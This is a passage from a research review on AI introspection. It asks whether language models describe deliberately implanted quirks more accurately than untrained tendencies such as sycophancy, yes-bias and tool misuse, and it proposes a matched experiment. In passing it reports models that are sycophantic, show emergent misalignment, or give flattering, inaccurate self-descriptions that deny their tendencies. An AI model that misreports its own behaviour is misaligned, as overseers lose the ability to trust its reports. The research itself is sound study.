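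Unlike the classifier, an adapter can also help a model describe a change in words. Models with either kind of adapter described how their behaviour had changed better than models without one, though their descriptions were less accurate for new categories. To get the correct answers for training, the researchers still had to run the harmful requests on all the models and their original versions. An adapter can save that work only for models fine-tuned later from the same original.

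## Whether accuracy is lower because no one trained the tendency on purpose

After researchers trained models to prefer gambles, the models described that preference almost perfectly. When models predicted in which subjects they would give in to a user, their predictions were close to useless. It is tempting to conclude that models know the habits someone gave them on purpose and are ignorant of the rest. That conclusion needs four premises:

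1. Models describe implanted quirks well.
2. They describe untargeted tendencies little better than a generic guess would.
3. Researchers measured the two kinds of accuracy in comparable ways.
4. The origin of a tendency explains the difference, rather than its strength, its breadth, its rarity among other models or the form of the question.

The first two hold in some experiments and fail in others. The third is mostly false, which leaves the fourth largely untested.

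### Quirks that models fail to describe

The experiment with fictional buyers best supports the first premise, because Plunkett and colleagues chose the new preferences at random and GPT-4o reported them far more accurately than the untuned model guessed them. The near-perfect scores for gambling support it less, because a model that had simply become more likely to say "risk" would also get them.

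In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found a quirk that models act on but can't describe. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating its own recipes, with the five ingredients replaced by substitutes such as olive oil. Another learned by reinforcement, and received more reward when its recipe contained fewer of the five. No training example stated the ban. The table gives results for 100 new dishes, averaged over three training runs per trained version.

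| Measure | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients (%) | 4 | 90 | 92 |
| Banned ingredients the model names as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers naming at least one, after a hint that training had banned some (%) | 65 | 19 | 19 |
| Dishes for which the model thinks a professional chef would use at least one (%) | 93 | 36 | 14 |

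Both versions learned the ban and became worse at describing it. Adding 20 training examples in which the model listed all five ingredients did not help.

The low scores may reflect a suppressed vocabulary more than missing self-knowledge. The last row shows that the trained models also stopped mentioning the ingredients when the question was about a professional chef, and the drop was largest in the version whose reward penalized the words themselves. A model can't report that it avoids garlic without writing "garlic", so a habit of avoiding something may generally be harder to report than a habit of doing something.

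The third row shows why baselines matter. The untrained model had no ban to report, so the hint was false for it, but it still named a banned ingredient 65% of the time.

Agarwal argues that the model can still access its constraints. Its lists of the ingredients it would personally use matched its recipes in 87.8% of cases, while a predictor based only on how often the model left out each ingredient scored 77.4%. But the recipes in that test left out garlic only 19% of the time, which is impossible for a model that avoids all five ingredients in 90% of dishes, so these results probably describe the model before it learned the ban. Listing ingredients is also so similar to writing the recipe that a match is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

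Success can also depend on details of training unrelated to the quirk. In Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Qwen3-32B learned to report its preferences accurately in a run that used the best of 15 randomly drawn training configurations, which the researchers selected partly by how accurate the reports were. They also tried 15 configurations on Google's Gemma-4 models. Every run that learned the preferences well produced either accurate reports (.8 or more) or poor ones (.3 or less), and both outcomes occurred in the larger model. The published introspection adapter gave equally inconsistent results when Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it on different quirks.

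So accuracy varies as much among implanted quirks as between those quirks and tendencies no one trained on purpose. The evidence supports only a narrower version of the first premise, that some models can describe some strongly trained quirks they could not have guessed.

### A tendency that models predicted without training

The main support for the second premise is that, for rates of behaviour, a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. The trait results also fit the premise. The self-ratings that Contreras collected correlated at only .09 with human ratings, so there was hardly any accuracy for a generic guess to explain.

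One result in the study of rates is hard to reconcile with this. Before Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict their own bias towards saying yes, they tested how well the models could already predict it from a few example questions. Across 40 categories, the predicted and measured biases correlated at .76 for both Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-72B, .46 for Llama-3.3-70B and −.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Presumably nobody set out to train this bias. It also barely correlates between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants should be little help in predicting it.

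Models may predict their bias toward answering yes by simulating themselves. A model could internally answer the few examples it sees and base its estimate on those answers, which would give it information about its own rate in particular. This seems more likely than models mainly spotting questions whose wording invites a yes, because if wording were the main cause, different models' biases should resemble one another. Self-simulation would help much less with predicting sycophancy, which takes two turns, or an airline agent's conduct over as many as 40 steps.

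If that is right, the second premise is true of behaviour that unfolds over a conversation but false of immediate one-word answers, at least for some models. Asking Gemma to predict Qwen's bias from the same examples would test this. If Qwen simulates its own answers, Gemma should do clearly worse than Qwen.

### One word against a ranking

Researchers have mostly asked models different questions about deliberately trained tendencies than about those no one trained on purpose. Bozoukov and colleagues asked models trained on insecure code "Is the code you write vulnerable?" and required a one-word answer. Guessing at random between yes and no would be right half the time. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict a rate in each of up to 33 conditions and scored how well the predictions tracked the measured rates.

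A rough way to compare these demands is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Choosing between "risk" and "safety" takes one bit. If predictions and measured values follow normal distributions and the conditions are independent, predictions that correlate at r with n measured values carry about

−(n/2) × log₂(1 − r²) bits.

With 23 exam subjects and a correlation of .24, the predictions carry about one bit of information. Weakly correlated predictions can therefore carry as much information as a perfect answer to "risk or safety?", although a generic guess may have supplied that bit. The result for the instilled weights holds up much better under this comparison than the result for the gambling quirk. The weights' correlation of .54 over 500 attributes carries about 124 bits, so an easy question can't explain that result.

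Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked, even for the same tendency. Blandfort and Pawar sometimes described two situations and asked the model which would produce more of the behaviour. Answers to this forced choice had an average correlation of .22 with measured behaviour, compared with .04 for direct estimates. The model did not see the test items in either case. For misuse of tools, the correlation was zero for direct estimates and .21 for the forced choice.

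Predicting some rates requires knowledge that answering a question about a quirk doesn't. For instance, predicting sycophancy perfectly requires knowing which exam questions the model would first get right and when it would give in.

The controls also differ. Researchers can measure how much of an implanted quirk a model could have guessed by questioning it before the fine-tuning, when it has no information about the quirk. No such earlier version exists for an untargeted tendency, so researchers ask the generic question of a model that already has the tendency. The control may therefore reflect some of the same information as the self-report, which would make it harder to beat than the control for an implanted quirk.

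### Raw and self-specific accuracy

*Raw accuracy* is how well a self-report matches behaviour. *Self-specific accuracy* is the part of that match that a generic guess could not have produced. The group of tendencies that scores higher on one measure may score lower on the other.

Suppose that nine in ten assistants end their replies with an offer of further help. A model that claims this habit will probably be right even if it has no information about itself. Nobody would guess that a model mentions tidal pools in every context, as one of Shenoy and colleagues' models did. Raw accuracy might be 90% for the common habit and 60% among models trained to have the strange one, even though only reporting the strange one requires information about the particular model. Researchers often choose unusual quirks to train, so raw scores can overstate how well models predict untargeted tendencies compared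 with trained ones.

| What GPT-4o or the other models reported | Own report (r) | Generic guess (r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, GPT-4o | .54 | .10 | .44 |
| Native weights, GPT-4o | .46 | unknown | unknown |
| Rates over nine evaluations, with test items shown | .24 | .28 | −.04 |

Raw accuracy is only .08 higher for instilled weights than for native ones. If a generic guess about the native weights had an accuracy of .40, self-specific accuracy would be .38 higher for instilled weights. If the guess had an accuracy of only .02, there would be no difference. The accuracy of that guess is missing, and it matters more to the comparison than either of the two numbers that Plunkett and colleagues measured.

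The .46 may also be too low. Plunkett and colleagues measured native weights in models they had already fine-tuned on random preferences, and such fine-tuning can make a model's reports match its choices less closely. Atkinson and colleagues observed this effect only for the characters used in training, but if it extends to new characters, GPT-4o without the fine-tuning would have described its native weights better.

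Subtracting one correlation from another only illustrates the point, because what a report adds to a guess depends on how much the two overlap. A partial correlation allows for this:

(r_own − r_guess × r_both) / √[(1 − r_guess²)(1 − r_both²)],

where r_both is the correlation between the report and the guess. Take the rates in the last row. Subtraction gives −.04, as if asking a model about itself were slightly worse than useless. The partial correlation is −.03 if r_both is .9, but .14 if r_both is .43, which is about the agreement that Blandfort and Pawar found between the two kinds of answer in their smaller models.

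Even the .14 would not establish self-knowledge, because combining two noisy guesses about the same thing usually predicts it better than either does alone. Swapping the two predictors in the formula gives .20, so the generic answers would add even more to the personal ones. For the instilled weights, the overlap hardly matters, since any r_both from 0 to .5 gives a partial correlation between .53 and .57. These figures are illustrations, because the last row averages over many models and evaluations, and because measurement noise differs between rows.

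### What intent could change

A company might fine-tune a model on customer conversations without noticing that they favour gambles. A researcher who wanted a gambling model might run the same training on the same conversations. The two models would be identical, so they would describe themselves identically. The trainer's intent can therefore affect how a model describes itself only indirectly, through something that usually accompanies that intent.

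Deliberately trained quirks differ from untargeted tendencies in several ways besides intent. A researcher can keep training until a model takes nearly every gamble, whereas sycophancy varies by subject. The training examples for a quirk all show the same behavior, while the data behind an untargeted tendency is scattered and often contradictory. The quirk is also usually rarer among other models, and the model learned it more recently. A few experiments separate the effect of recency from that of intent.

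| | Fine-tuning added it recently | It was there before the last stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gambling: nearly all answers correct | Two older quirks: 8% and 10% of answers correct, even with an adapter |
| Not in the training examples | Emergent misalignment: self-ratings and measured harmfulness correlated at .79. Safety shifts in public models: under a third of unaided answers correct | Rates of behaviour: .24 with test items, no better than a generic guess |

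The scores are on different scales, so only large differences matter. The best evidence that a tendency's origin affects accuracy comes from the two older quirks. Correct answers about the same two quirks were more than twice as common when Shenoy and colleagues added them after training the adapter. But the researchers intended the quirks both times, so the result suggests that recency matters more than intent. Vaugrante and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment also supports this, since the models reported a broader harmfulness that their training examples did not include.

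Both results have other explanations. The adapter's training ignored whatever all the copies shared, and the trivia models may have given "harmful" as just another wrong answer. The results from the public models are also evidence that recency alone is not enough, although their task was harder.

Differences in strength can't explain all the differences in accuracy. Some Gemma runs gave accurate reports and others gave poor ones, though they had learned the preferences about equally well, from the same kind of training data, and were asked the same questions. Intent, breadth, rarity and question form don't explain that gap either.

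### Four explanations

Fine-tuning may store a quirk as a single feature, early enough in the network for the model to use it when describing itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that can state something their training examples only implied. They found that in early layers, a single direction extracted from a fine-tuning adapter worked as well as the adapter on the task they studied, though its results varied more and generalised less well.

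Atkinson and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 of 64, both for choosing and for reporting. In inaccurate reporters, it still mattered most for reporting at layer 38, but for choosing it mattered most at layer 49. The researchers also ranked an adapter's components by their importance for one task, kept only the top ones and tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

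If this explanation is right, models should accurately describe any tendency controlled by one early direction, including unintended ones. Refusal is a possible test case, because Agarwal cites research that traced it to a single direction in a model's activity. Self-ratings of guardedness should then be accurate, but in Contreras's study their correlation with human ratings was −.14. This is mild evidence that control by a single direction isn't enough. It is only mild because a model must also know how guarded other models are to rank itself correctly, and because the refusal direction may lie too late in the network.

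Blandfort and Pawar suggest instead that a model can't directly report a rate because no single forward pass (the computation that produces one token) represents it. Rates would then be hard to predict whether or not anyone trained them on purpose. A model trained to give in on 40% of law questions and 10% of history questions should predict those rates as badly as it predicts its natural ones. It should do better with a quirk that affects every answer in the same way, such as always preferring gambles. The yes-bias results fit this explanation only if the models simulated answers to the examples they were given.

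The third explanation is that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, while pretraining includes plenty of text about AI assistants in general. This is probably true, but it can't explain the contrast by itself, because GPT-4o had received no such reward when it described its instilled weights.

If models predict these tendencies poorly mainly because they were never rewarded for accurate reports, training on accurate reports should help with tendencies of every origin. Blandfort and Pawar tested this strictly by training three models to predict how many more or fewer yes answers in 100 they would give than a typical model, so the correct answer reflected only what was specific to each model. Predictions of the yes-bias improved from .47 to .84 for Llama and from −.12 to .58 for DeepSeek. For discrimination, which the training did not cover, the improvement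 beyond what other models' behaviour could explain was .40 for Gemma, .11 for Llama and −.04 for DeepSeek. Llama's figure means little because its own behaviour had shifted so much. DeepSeek improved by .15 on sycophancy instead. Training on self-reports helps with the tendency it covers, but its effect on others is unpredictable.

Finally, post-training may teach an assistant to describe itself favourably, and later quirk training partly overwrites that description. If so, direct reports should fail mainly where one answer is flattering, and indirect questions should do better. The forced choice did work better for misuse of tools, but the generic question also reached .26, so the information the forced choice recovered may not be specific to the model being tested. Direct reports also failed on discrimination (−.11), where neither a high nor a low rate is flattering. A learned self-description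 therefore explains the denials better than the wrong rankings.

### A matched test

An experiment would settle this if it compared how accurately the same tendency is predicted in two models that show it at the same rates, one where it arose without deliberate training and one where it was trained in on purpose. The bias towards answering yes is a good candidate because it differs between models, has no obviously flattering answer, and is easy to measure precisely.

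Take two models, A and B, with different patterns of yes-bias across question categories. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of A on B's answers until its pattern matched B's, and a copy of B on A's answers until its pattern matched A's. Each pattern would then exist in a natural and an implanted form. All four models would answer the same questions in new conversations, including one about their overall bias and one about the rate in each category. The effect of origin would be

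The measure is how much more accurate B is than A on A's pattern, averaged with how much more accurate A is than B on B's pattern.

If the four accuracies, in that order, were .55, .40, .65 and .30, the effect would be (.15 + .35) / 2 = .25. Each model and each pattern appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the effect doesn't depend on whether one model is better at reporting in general or one pattern is easier to guess.

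Every model would also answer the questions about AI assistants in general, and the original A and B would predict each other's patterns. Those answers would show how much of each accuracy score was self-specific. The researchers should also fine-tune another copy of each model on its own answers. That would make the tendency recent without changing it much, so any improvement in reports would point to recency. They would have to measure behaviour again after every round of training. Because the Gemma results varied so much, they should also try several training configurations and choose among them without looking at the reports.

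The sample of categories has to be large. With 40 categories, a difference between correlations of .30 and .60 could fall within the margin of error of a single comparison. With all 151 of Blandfort and Pawar's categories, the margin would shrink to roughly the difference between .30 and .49.

| Explanation | Expected result | Variation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact feature stored early | Implanted pattern reported better | Train only late layers: the advantage should disappear |
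| No single forward pass represents a rate | Both forms reported poorly, category by category | Show examples with one-word answers: both should improve |
| No reward for tracking oneself | No difference | Reward accurate reports: both should improve equally |
| Learned self-description | Little difference for yes-bias, a larger one for sycophancy | Repeat post-training after implanting: the advantage should disappear |

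Atkinson and colleagues came close to this design. They compared native with implanted preferences by asking Qwen3 models the same questions about the same characters before and after fine-tuning. In the run that compared model sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its original accuracy in reporting. So the models mostly reported native preferences with higher raw accuracy, the opposite of what the four-premise argument predicts. But they could have guessed their native preferences from common sense, which would not have helped with the implanted ones because those were random. To remove that advantage, researchers could implant preferences that another model has naturally, keep only those on which the two models disagree, and have a third model guess both sets.
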